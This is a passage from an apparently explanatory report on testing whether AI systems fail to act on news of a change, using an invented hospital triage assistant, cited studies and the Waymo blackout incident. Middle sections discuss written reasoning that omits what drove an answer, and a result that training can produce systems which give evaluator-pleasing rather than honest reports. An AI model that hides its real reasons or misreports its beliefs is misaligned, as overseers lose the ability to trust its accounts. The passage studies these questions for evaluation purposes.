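| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 94% | 69% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B picked up the new condition more often but got the puzzle right about half as often. In about 60% of its attempts (0.96 × 0.62), it picked up the condition and still gave a wrong answer. This resembles the 35 triage runs that described the change but still marked the patient "urgent". Longer reasoning doesn't always strengthen the old pattern, though. Thinking made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on one set of mathematics problems the reasoning model o3-mini did somewhat better than the ordinary model Jang and colleagues compared it with.

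Qwen3-32B scored 33% on altered competition problems. Hints, such as a statement that the problem contained no typing errors, raised its score to between 38% and 45%, a small gain given margins of error of about 7 points. Cutting its thinking short raised the score to 54% but lowered its score on the original problems from 75% to 31%. An examiner who limits a system's reasoning to stop it from using an outdated heuristic should therefore also test it on ordinary cases.

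In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in models with thinking switched off. They removed the trick from 30 riddles by changing a few words in each. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday and, three days later, leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer no longer depends on the horse's name. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people scored 50.5% and 80.5%, so the altered riddles weren't hard in themselves.

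In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is good evidence that the learned answer interfered. The drop in accuracy varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and answered 91% of all the questions correctly. None of the nine models used extended thinking, so the experiment doesn't repeat Jang and colleagues' comparison or show how these models would do with thinking on.

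This experiment showed the models the altered riddles without telling them that anything had changed. Some models may have overlooked a detail that they would have noticed if told directly. An examiner could test this by adding a condition in which the models are told beforehand that the riddle differs from the well-known one.

### Change shown only by feedback

Sometimes a system has to infer an unannounced change from its mistakes. The standard test of this ability in people is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. If the player keeps using the old rule, psychologists call this a perseverative error.

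Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a 64-round version to five models and 120 people. DeepSeek-R1 made about as many correct matches as the people did, and GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more. But those four models made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas the people made fewer.

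That sounds like rigidity, but a flawless player would show the same pattern. Suppose that each of the three rules points to a different card. The player can't know that the rule has changed until the old one fails, so every change costs one perseverative error. Two rules are then left, and the player guesses wrong half the time:

Perseverative errors per change: 1

Other errors per change: 0.5

A high proportion of perseverative errors may therefore only mean that a system makes few other mistakes. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, avoid the problem by counting only returns to a rule that feedback has already ruled out since the last change:

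perseverative rate = (turns that follow a ruled-out rule) / (turns on which at least one rule has been ruled out)

A player who makes no mistakes scores zero. The researchers tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they described the cards in words, the best models matched or exceeded a group of 11 people. Models generally did worse with pictures of the cards. With pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by going back to a rule they had seen fail.

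de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, got a very different result. Six open models from 2024 were right on only 27% to 44% of turns, and matched by the previous rule on 31% to 50%. They didn't improve with more turns under the same rule, and they got worse as the conversation went on. A player who stuck to one rule throughout would have been right about a third of the time.

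These results conflict partly because the studies tested different models. The six open models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers did not let them reason step by step. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o did well without being a reasoning model, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came last of the five models in its study. The tests also differed in form. Li and colleagues listed all the earlier choices and their outcomes in each prompt, which makes a failed rule easier to spot than in a long conversation.

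The errors may not have the same cause in every model. The smallest Gemma model in the study by de Langis and colleagues chose by the current rule on 27% of turns, by the previous rule on 36%, and made other errors on 36%. Picking one of the three rules at random on every turn would produce nearly the same figures. That model probably never learned the previous rule, so it could not have been persisting with it. The smallest Qwen model's figures were 44%, 50% and 6%, which are harder to explain by random choice.

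Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, counts a return to the old option as perseveration only if the agent had settled on it before the change. Agents arranged meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without notice, and calls to the others failed. Ye saved each session just before a change and continued it in several ways, including one with no change. The table compares that control with a switch to a group that had never worked before.

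| Share of turns on which the agent completed the task | No change | Switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

Gemini failed on a fifth of turns even without the switch, so an examiner who hadn't run the control would have blamed the switch for all of its failures. GPT-5.5 kept completing tasks because it tended to call several groups at once. Only 25% of its calls after the switch went to the working group, so a test that measured the share of correct calls would have rated it as poorly adapted.

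Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye measured adaptation by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so a perfect score is 1. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.25 to 0.32. The first two models could act on the feedback once they had a policy for doing so. The other two may have been unable to follow the policy, or the instruction may not have been enough to override their routines.

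In all these tests, the system learned the old rule in the same session, from a few dozen turns at most. A heuristic from training may rest on thousands of examples, so a system that does well at card sorting may still keep using "ambulance means urgent".

The examiner can test the triage assistant by showing it a doctor's verdict after each mark. This feedback is less clear-cut than a failed card match, because one ambulance patient in five wasn't urgent even under the old conditions. The earlier sequential test of the rule needed about six labels on average to detect the change, so errors on the first six ambulance patients shouldn't count as perseverative. The examiner could show one copy verdicts in the new proportion, with 6 urgent patients in 20, and a control copy verdicts in the old proportion, with 16 in 20. If both copies then mark the same new notes "urgent" equally often, the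 verdicts have had no visible effect. If the control copy also drops the rule after its first sprained ankle, it is overreacting to a kind of case that also occurred under the old conditions.

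## Deciding between ignorance and adherence

At the invented hospital, the notice about ambulances cut the triage assistant's errors on 100 patients with minor signs from 90 to 40. Ignorance explains the 50 errors that disappeared. The false notice worked almost as well, so the assistant may have followed the announcement without weighing the figures, but even then it had been ignorant of the announcement. The other 40 errors could have several causes, which the examiner can narrow down with two further tests, the question about the change and the direct request for the new behaviour.

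| After the true notice | Question about the change | Direct request for the new behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly stop | Right | Succeeds | Ignorance |
| Errors continue | Wrong | Succeeds | The news did not register |
| Errors continue | Right | Succeeds | Adherence |
| Errors continue | Right | Fails | Lack of ability |

A real system will rarely fit a single row, so the examiner has to estimate how many errors belong in each.

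### How much of the error is adherence

Let E mean that a copy with the true notice wrongly marks a patient "urgent". Let K mean that the copy has registered the news, judging by its answer to the question about the change. Every error comes either from a copy that registered the news or from one that didn't:

P(E) = P(E and K) + P(E and not K)

The last term can't be larger than P(not K), the share of copies that failed to register the news. In the invented test this was 5%, so

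P(E and K) ≥ P(E) − P(not K) = 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35

Of the original 90 points of error, ignorance therefore explains 50 and adherence at least 35. The last 5 could be either.

If the same copies mark the patients and answer the question, the examiner can count the errors made by copies that answered correctly. The bound is for cases where different copies answer the question, because the examiner then has two percentages but can't tell how they overlap.

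Attributing the 35 points to adherence assumes, among other things, that a copy that answers correctly has registered the news. A copy that missed the news would still answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so 5% wrong answers would suggest that 10% of copies had missed it, and the bound would fall to 30 points. Asking how the mix has changed instead makes lucky guesses much rarer.

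A more doubtful assumption is that the assistant could have judged all these patients correctly. When the examiner told it to go by clinical signs alone, it still flagged 14 of the 100. If it lacks the ability to judge those 14, and none of them overlap with the copies that missed the news, the bound falls to

0.40 − 0.05 − 0.14 = 0.21

The calculation also assumes that the notice never changed a right mark to a wrong one. With only 100 runs, the 35 has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. Even the strict figure of 21 indicates substantial adherence, but an examiner who reports 35 should also report the assumptions behind it.

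Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give a rule for checking whether factual questions can support this kind of conclusion at all. Take a group S of situations in which the correct answers to all the questions are the same, and let G(s) be the set of right actions in situation s. The questions are sufficient only if at least one action is right in every situation in the group:

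⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

Asking only "Has the mix of ambulance patients changed?" fails this test because the answer is the same for a patient with a sprained ankle and one with a heart attack, who need different marks. The examiner also has to ask about the patient's clinical signs. If a copy has been told about the change but mistakes a sprain for a fracture, its error isn't a case of adherence.

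### Outcome devaluation in animals

Adherence is a pattern of behaviour, and it can have more than one cause. Animal psychologists met the same problem with rats that kept pressing a lever after the food it delivered had become worthless. Their standard test is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used in a classic study of 1981:

1. Train a rat to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, make the food worthless to the rat, for instance by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea.
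3. Bring the rat back to the lever, deliver no food, and compare its pressing with that of rats whose food kept its value.

A rat that presses less than the control rats is using what it has learned about the food, so its pressing is goal-directed, while one that presses just as much is responding to the lever out of habit.

Rats show both patterns. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that each delivered a different food. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed less on the lever that had delivered it. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats with long training pressed for a drink about as often whether or not researchers had paired it with nausea.

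The test has to withhold the food because a rat that keeps receiving it can learn from each bad experience to stop pressing, even if the original response was a habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes a group of rats that ignored the devaluation while no food came, but pressed less once pressing delivered the nauseating food again. They had also visited the food tray less during the test without food, which suggests that the food had already lost its value to them even though they kept pressing.

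Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain how a learning program can produce either pattern. One kind of program stores a single number, Q, for the reward it expects from an action, and adjusts it after each attempt. When the reward r follows immediately, the update is

Q ← Q + η (r − Q)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose pressing was worth 1, the food is now worth 0, and η is 0.1. After n attempts that deliver the worthless food, Q is 0.9ⁿ, so it takes seven attempts to fall below half. Before the first attempt it doesn't fall at all. Another kind of program stores which action leads to which outcome and looks up what the outcome is worth now. Its estimate drops to 0 as soon as the food loses its value, at the price of more computation for every choice.

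### A proposed version for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a way to run this test on an AI agent. There are no results so far. They designed it to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour in people, but the same theories could explain why an agent keeps using an outdated heuristic. The agent may have only a weak record of which response leads to which outcome, or the link from the cue to the response may be so strong that it overrides a good record.

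In their design, an agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The researchers then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent about it, and test the agent without feedback. The two explanations predict different results if the agent keeps responding:

| Test | Weak knowledge of outcomes | Strong habit |
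|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Persists about equally after both | Persists only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Often wrong | Right |
| Silence the internal link from cue to response | Still persists | Stops persisting |

Schulz and Scheuber consider silencing the most informative test, but an outside examiner can't silence anything inside the system. A language model could produce the expected pattern in the other two tests by continuing a familiar story, because its training text includes descriptions of habits.

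To check for that, they propose a "told copy", which is the agent from before the training in question, with the training history in its prompt as text. If the told copy also persists, reading about the history is enough to produce the behaviour, and the result gives no evidence that training built a habit. If it doesn't persist, training produced something that the description did not. The researchers must first show that the told copy can use such a description on some other task, since a small model might fail to use any description. For the triage assistant, the vendor would have to supply the version from before it trained on hospital records. None of the 43 published studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed had run this control.

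A simpler devaluation test needs only ordinary access to the assistant. Suppose the invented hospital has a fast-track team for urgent patients. The examiner tells one copy of the assistant that the team is off duty tonight and that anyone sent there will wait longer, tells a control copy that the team is working normally, and asks both where to send each patient. If the first copy chooses by outcome, it should stop using the team. If it still sends ambulance patients there and can report that the team is off duty, this looks like habit. If it can't report that, it may not have registered that the outcome changed. The examiner should ask where to send each patient rather than whether the patient is urgent, because an accurate assistant would still call urgent patients urgent when the team is off duty.

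### Right answers and wrong actions

Language models can work out the right action and then take another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, call this the knowing-doing gap. They gave Gemma 2 27B, now an old model, a row of buttons with unknown average rewards. They asked it to calculate a score for each button, with higher scores for buttons that had given high rewards or had rarely been tried, and then press the highest-scoring one. It worked out the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

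This looks like adherence to whatever has worked so far. But when the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the algorithm it was supposed to follow. The gap between them may therefore have come mostly from the model not having tried some of the buttons.

Li and colleagues looked for a similar gap in much newer systems. They tested the reasoning model GPT-6.1 and 17 fast systems, most of them built to choose an action from a list without writing any reasoning. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked the systems what to do next and, separately, factual questions about the situation. In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

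That figure is high mainly because these systems seldom misread a situation, so it doesn't show that reading correctly hardly helps. One of them, JEV, got all the facts right in 83% of situations. If its reading had no bearing on its actions, about 83% of its errors would have come in those situations, but only 73% did. JEV chose wrongly 21% of the time after reading correctly and 38% of the time after a misreading. Many of the actions counted as errors for GPT-6.1 also weren't mistakes. In one of the simulated worlds, 96% of the actions counted as wrong after a correct reading were as good as the official answer.

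Their experiment with customer-service records is closer to the triage case. They edited one field in a record so that the company's policy now required a different action. Four strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. The best result for any system was 72%. When told outright that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, the same four systems followed the new rules in 90% to 99% of situations. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an examiner should test a system both with a plain statement of the change and with a change that appears only in the records.

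A system that has the facts can still act wrongly for reasons other than keeping to an old rule. Li and colleagues also built situations in which a short list of rules and a few facts fully determined the right action. JEV had trouble bringing scattered facts together. It chose correctly every time when it received only the facts, but 79% of the time when it had to find them in a long record. Adding JEV's own earlier answers to the record raised its score to 97%, while adding irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%. Another system, Clef, mostly went wrong by acting on true facts that had nothing to do with the rules, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points.

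The examiner can use this method on the triage assistant's 35 points. The examiner adds the assistant's own answers to the note, that most ambulance patients are now minor cases and that this patient has a sprained ankle, and has the assistant mark the patient again. If most of the errors disappear, the assistant probably had trouble combining the facts, although a second reminder could also overcome a weak habit. If the errors remain, a strong habit becomes more likely.

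Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured the distance between information and action more directly, using the internal activity of the model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid. Let q(s) be the probability that the model is in state s, as estimated from that activity, and let g(s, a) be the value of where action a leads, as estimated from the model's own choices. The belief-action gap for the action a that the model took is

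max over a′ of Σ q(s) g(s, a′) − Σ q(s) g(s, a)

The gap is zero if no other action would have been better according to the model's own estimated beliefs and values. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Errors in the estimates may account for part of the gap, since the estimated values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, with four actions to choose from. In the paper's three clearest examples, which don't depend on these estimates, the model chose to walk in a direction that it correctly reported as blocked when asked separately.

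### Scores far below chance

A system might also register the news but answer questions about it wrongly. The bound would then include it with the copies that missed the news, and the estimate of adherence would be too low.

Clinical neuropsychologists look for something similar in patients who may be exaggerating a memory problem. Schulz and Scheuber describe a recognition test with two options per question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of the questions right, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. Suppose an AI system gets 30 of 100 two-option questions right. Guessing would give an average of 50, and the chance of getting 30 or fewer right by guessing is about 1 in 25,000.

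The score also gives a rough minimum for how many answers the system had. Suppose it has the answer to a share k of the questions, gets all of those wrong, and guesses the rest:

(1 − k) / 2 = 0.30, so k = 0.40

If it sometimes answers correctly when it has the answer, k must be larger. The estimate has a standard error of about 9 points.

An AI system can also score below chance by following a misleading cue. BERT was right on only 4% to 16% of the HANS sentences where its shortcuts failed, which is no reason to think it had worked out the right answers and avoided them. Before any notice, the triage assistant is right about only 10 of 100 minor ambulance patients because it also follows a misleading cue. Low scores are evidence of hidden knowledge only on questions where no old rule favours the wrong answer. The examiner could show copies of the assistant two similarly worded statements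 in random order, one from the notice and one invented, and ask which one they had read. A score of 30 out of 100 on this test would be much harder to explain by a misleading cue.

### What stated reasons are worth

The assistant may explain, for example, that most ambulance patients now have minor conditions but it marks them "urgent" to be safe. If that is the real reason, the assistant is following the heuristic as a deliberate policy rather than out of habit. How far an examiner can trust the explanation depends on whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

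A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looked inside five models and found that concepts which influenced the answer did not always appear in the written reasoning. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

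Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. Deleting a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. It changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time when the task was to judge whether a review was positive, and 9% of the time in mathematics.

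Written reasoning can matter even when deleting a sentence rarely changes the answer. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Single sentences were rarely indispensable, perhaps because the model could work out the missing step from the rest. In three models whose answers usually stayed the same after a deletion, reviews with conflicting cues made changes more common, and 28% to 35% of deletions changed the answer. A patient with a sprained ankle who arrives by ambulance also presents conflicting cues, so the assistant's reasoning may affect its decision more there than on easy patients.

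Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier. Reasons that appear after the preference settles can't have produced the choice. The earlier reasoning did influence the choice, since the forced choices changed when the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision.

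An examiner can use a stated reason as a prediction to test. If the assistant flags patients to be safe, its marks should respond to the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that a patient is urgent, M the cost of missing an urgent patient, and F the cost of a false alarm. Marking the patient "urgent" makes sense if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose 2% of ambulance patients with minor signs turn out to be urgent. Caution then justifies flagging them as urgent only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The examiner can tell one copy of the assistant that a miss is 200 times as bad and another that the two errors are equally bad. If both copies flag the same patients, caution is a poor explanation. If the second copy flags far fewer, the assistant can adjust to how bad each error is, and its stated reason becomes more credible.

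This test won't always distinguish a choice from a habit. An assistant might have a policy of using the old rule until its developers withdraw it, whatever the consequences. It would then behave exactly like an assistant with a strong habit, and no list of signs could distinguish the two. The examiner could try a notice from the developers withdrawing the rule, but an assistant acting from habit might also drop the rule simply because the message is more forceful.

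### When keeping the old answer is sensible

A system may be right to keep a conclusion against its own stated judgment. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that the part of a system that keeps or drops conclusions may use information that the system's self-assessment lacks.

In Agolli's example, a reliable evaluator has warned a system against 1,000 of its conclusions. The reasoning was sound in 100 of these cases and faulty in 900. The system has an internal signal that appears in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the faulty ones. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a faulty one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores zero. A system that always obeys the warning scores 0, and one that always ignores it scores −800. One that keeps a conclusion only when the signal appears scores 95 − 45 = 50, even though it may be unable to explain why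 it kept those conclusions. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown a current system works this way.

This defence doesn't apply to the invented assistant's 35 points, because the examiner wrote all 100 notes with minor signs. With real patients, the examiner should check what happened to the patients the assistant flagged despite the notice. If they turn out to be urgent more often than the ambulance patients it told to wait, the assistant may be picking up something useful in the notes, in which case what looks like adherence is partly good judgment.

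### Beliefs and hidden knowledge

The examiner needs only the notice, the answers and the marks to find that an assistant is adherent, and doesn't have to decide whether it believes the news. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and about what a belief is. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains, some accounts require an internal representation, while others define belief by how something is disposed to behave. An assistant that answers questions as if the news were true but marks patients as if it were false has only some of the dispositions that go with believing it.

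The paper's main result is about training a system to report honestly what it has learned, including things its developers can't observe. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers it judges correct, and that it makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. A system that reports its own best guess then earns the same rewards in training as one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. A training method that treats all equally capable systems alike may produce either one, so it can't guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn, a system that performs as well as possible in all conditions will give the answers the evaluator would accept.

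The proofs assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the system is never mistaken about what it directly observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. The main result shows that dishonest answers are possible, but not how likely they are. It also does not rule out methods that favour honest systems in some other way, such as by examining their internal workings.

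The theorem is about training, so it doesn't make a single test worthless. The examiner wrote the notice and can check whether the assistant describes the change correctly. But if the assistant is asked whether the notice affected its mark, the examiner has no independent answer to compare with the reply, and training may have rewarded replies that only sound right to people. Comparing copies with and without the notice is a better way to find out.

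Studies of a model's internal activity give some idea of what outside tests miss. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous. Its written answers detected 65 of the hazards (45%). A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The paper calls this a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and behaviour, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while the 45% is the detection rate at one threshold, where the model also raised false alarms on 16% of harmless cases. A fair comparison would use the classifier's detection rate at the same false-alarm rate.

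The classifier's task may also have been easier than it seems. Doctors wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised which cases doctors had written would already reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The classifier's actual score was higher, which suggests that the model's activity contained information about danger that its answers often didn't reflect. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have concluded that the information wasn't there.

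## Recording the finding and choosing a remedy

The invented triage assistant makes some errors because it lacks information about the new ambulance service, and others because it still follows the old rule. The hospital therefore needs more than one remedy, and the examiner's report has to give the evidence for each.

### Findings and remedies

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Exclude first | Remedy |
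|---|---|---|---|
| Rule still sound | New labels for cases with the cue meet the agreed standard | Labels that the system has influenced; too few labels | Keep the rule and set a date for the next check |
| Ability lost | The system fails when asked directly, in several wordings, on cases no harder than before | A misunderstood request; a faulty input field | Retrain or replace; send these cases to people meanwhile |
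| Information missing | Nothing the system reads contains the news, and a true notice removes errors | An effect of any extra text | Add a notice or a new field |
| Information not sought | The system finds the news when asked about it, but rarely looks in ordinary work | A broken search tool; checks that cost more than they save | Prompt a check at the point of decision, or run it for the system |
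| Information taken in but not acted on | Errors continue after a true notice, although the system reports the change and can do the new task | Trouble combining facts; a good reason to keep the rule | Retrain, edit or replace the system |
| Cause undetermined | The tests conflict, or nobody can run the decisive one | A gap that one more test could fill | Limit the harm and name the missing evidence |

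The exclusions come first because they are usually easier to test and fix. If new software records ambulance patients as walk-ins, repairing it takes far less work than retraining the assistant, and retraining on the faulty records could make things worse. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) suggests training a small "shadow" model on recent data and comparing it with the system in use. If both do badly, the fault may be in the inputs or the labels. If the shadow model does clearly better, the world has probably changed and the system is outdated.

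A notice is the quickest remedy for missing information. Documentation removed most of the outdated code in the study by Ashik and colleagues, though in *Experience Rot* an instruction to read the documentation worked only when it was placed next to the request. A false notice changed the triage assistant's marks almost as much as a true one, so if the hospital relies on notices, it has to control who can write them.

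For this assistant, the hospital could add the notice today, have nurses recheck ambulance patients, and ask the vendor to retrain the system to fix the remaining errors. If the cause were undetermined, the hospital could still justify the nurses' checks, but not the cost of retraining.

### When keeping the old rule is right

A system that keeps its rule after a notice may be right, because the notice may be false. The change may also be temporary. Katz gives an example in which retraining costs about $1,000 and outdated forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining saves money only if the forecasts would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If retraining also takes five days, the old model stays in use during that time, so the change has to last more than seven days. For a three-day ambulance strike, a notice with an expiry date is better than retraining, and it won't leave the hospital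 with a system trained for a strike that has ended.

The rule may also be a safeguard that the system has no authority to drop. Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to confirm every "can wait" mark for a patient with chest pain. Even if the assistant has good evidence that the check is no longer needed, it should report that evidence and keep waiting for the nurse. If it could drop the check whenever it judged the evidence strong enough, anyone able to plant a convincing notice could remove the safeguard. An examiner who finds that the system still follows the rule should therefore find out who may change it, and test whether the system stops when that person withdraws the rule, before calling the behavior a fault.

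### How likely the change has to be

Whoever has authority over the rule can calculate how likely a change must be before dropping the rule is cheaper. Let p be the probability that the change is real. Let A be the extra cost of dropping the rule if nothing has changed, and K the extra cost of keeping it if the change is real. Dropping the rule has the lower expected cost if

p × K > (1 − p) × A

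which gives the threshold

p > A / (A + K)

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives it as 1 / (1 + B / H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

Katz's simpler rule is to retrain if p exceeds the cost of retraining needlessly divided by the cost of leaving a real change alone. The two rules agree if retraining costs the same whether or not the change is real and removes the whole loss. With a retraining cost of $1,000 and a loss of $4,000, A is $1,000 and K is $4,000 − $1,000 = $3,000, so both rules give a threshold of 25%. If retraining removes only part of the loss, K is smaller and the first rule's threshold is higher than Katz's.

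At the invented hospital, the alternative to the ambulance rule is to tell the assistant to go by clinical signs. In the earlier tests, the assistant without this instruction missed 3% of ambulance patients with serious signs and flagged 90% of those with minor signs. With the instruction, it missed 9% and flagged 14%. Suppose serious signs always mean an urgent case, and the hospital considers a missed urgent patient as bad as 10 false alarms.

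| Invented figures, per 100 ambulance patients | Keep the rule | Go by clinical signs |
|---|---|---|
| No change, 80 urgent | 2.4 missed, 18 false alarms: cost 42 | 7.2 missed, 2.8 false alarms: cost 74.8 |
| Real change, 30 urgent | 0.9 missed, 63 false alarms: cost 72 | 2.7 missed, 9.8 false alarms: cost 36.8 |

A = 74.8 − 42 = 32.8

K = 72 − 36.8 = 35.2

Threshold = 32.8 / (32.8 + 35.2) = 48%

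Suppose that before checking any labels, the hospital puts the chance of a change at 10%. If the next ambulance patient is not urgent, the odds of a change, initially 1 to 9, rise by a factor of 3.5, which makes the probability 28%. That isn't enough to drop the rule. If five of seven patients are not urgent, the probability is 89%, which is enough to drop it.

Katz recommends doubling and halving the assumed harms to see whether the decision changes. If a missed patient is as bad as 5 false alarms, the threshold falls to 17%, and if it is as bad as 20, the threshold rises to 82%. The decision after seven labels stays the same in both cases, but the decision after one label doesn't.

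If the hospital counts one missed urgent patient as being as bad as 30 false alarms, it should keep the rule even if the change is certain. The rule would then be much less accurate than the alternative, but it would miss fewer urgent patients. A better remedy in that case is to improve the assistant's judgement of clinical signs, because dropping the rule without that improvement would do more harm than good.

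### Waymo cars at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, some at junctions with dark signals. Waymo's own account describes something other than an outdated learned heuristic, although the incident looks like one.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025). A car may also request a "confirmation check" from a remote worker. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", and they had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that a car waits until somebody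 answers its request.

The confirmation check is therefore a designed procedure, since the company chose it and wrote it down. Learned behaviour may still help decide which junctions are uncertain enough for a request, but Waymo doesn't say whether it does. The cars were also following a safeguard when they waited, because they weren't allowed to cross without an answer. Anything outdated was therefore in the company's procedure, and retraining the cars to wait less would be the wrong remedy.

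Such a procedure can work for years and then fail suddenly when requests start to queue. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute from cars. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute. At 25 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request waits seven and a half minutes. The junction may look the same to the car in both cases, but waiting has become a much worse choice. If the car's input doesn't include the length of the queue, this is a relation shift.

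The public record supports the finding that the procedure was no longer adequate. Waymo acknowledges that slow answers left some cars standing at junctions and added to congestion. In its filing, the company reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo also says that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, so the total doesn't measure how often the confirmation check failed.

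*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which gives the city's side, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that its staff had more urgent work than recording every incident.

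A general loss of ability is unlikely, given the 7,000 crossings. But the cars presumably requested help at the harder junctions, and the record doesn't show whether they could have crossed those safely on their own. The timing fits a backlog fairly well, since Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until requests surged at about 5 pm. However, firefighters found a Waymo car blocking traffic near the burning substation at 2:20 pm, before the surge.

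Missing information is plausibly part of the cause. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and is meant to reduce their requests. It has also set up an alert for surges in requests. These remedies show what the company thinks went wrong, but its filing includes no results from a later outage. A stronger test would replay the evening's recordings in simulation, with and without the blackout mark, and count the requests and unsafe crossings in each.

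The record does not show that the cars failed to look for information, since requesting confirmation is a way of looking for it. It also cannot show that they ignored news of the blackout, which would require evidence that the news had reached them and that they could have acted on it.

Some of the stops may have had other causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which could have kept requests or answers from getting through. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To tell these causes apart, an examiner would need the time of each request and answer, the state of the connection, and the location and length of each stop.

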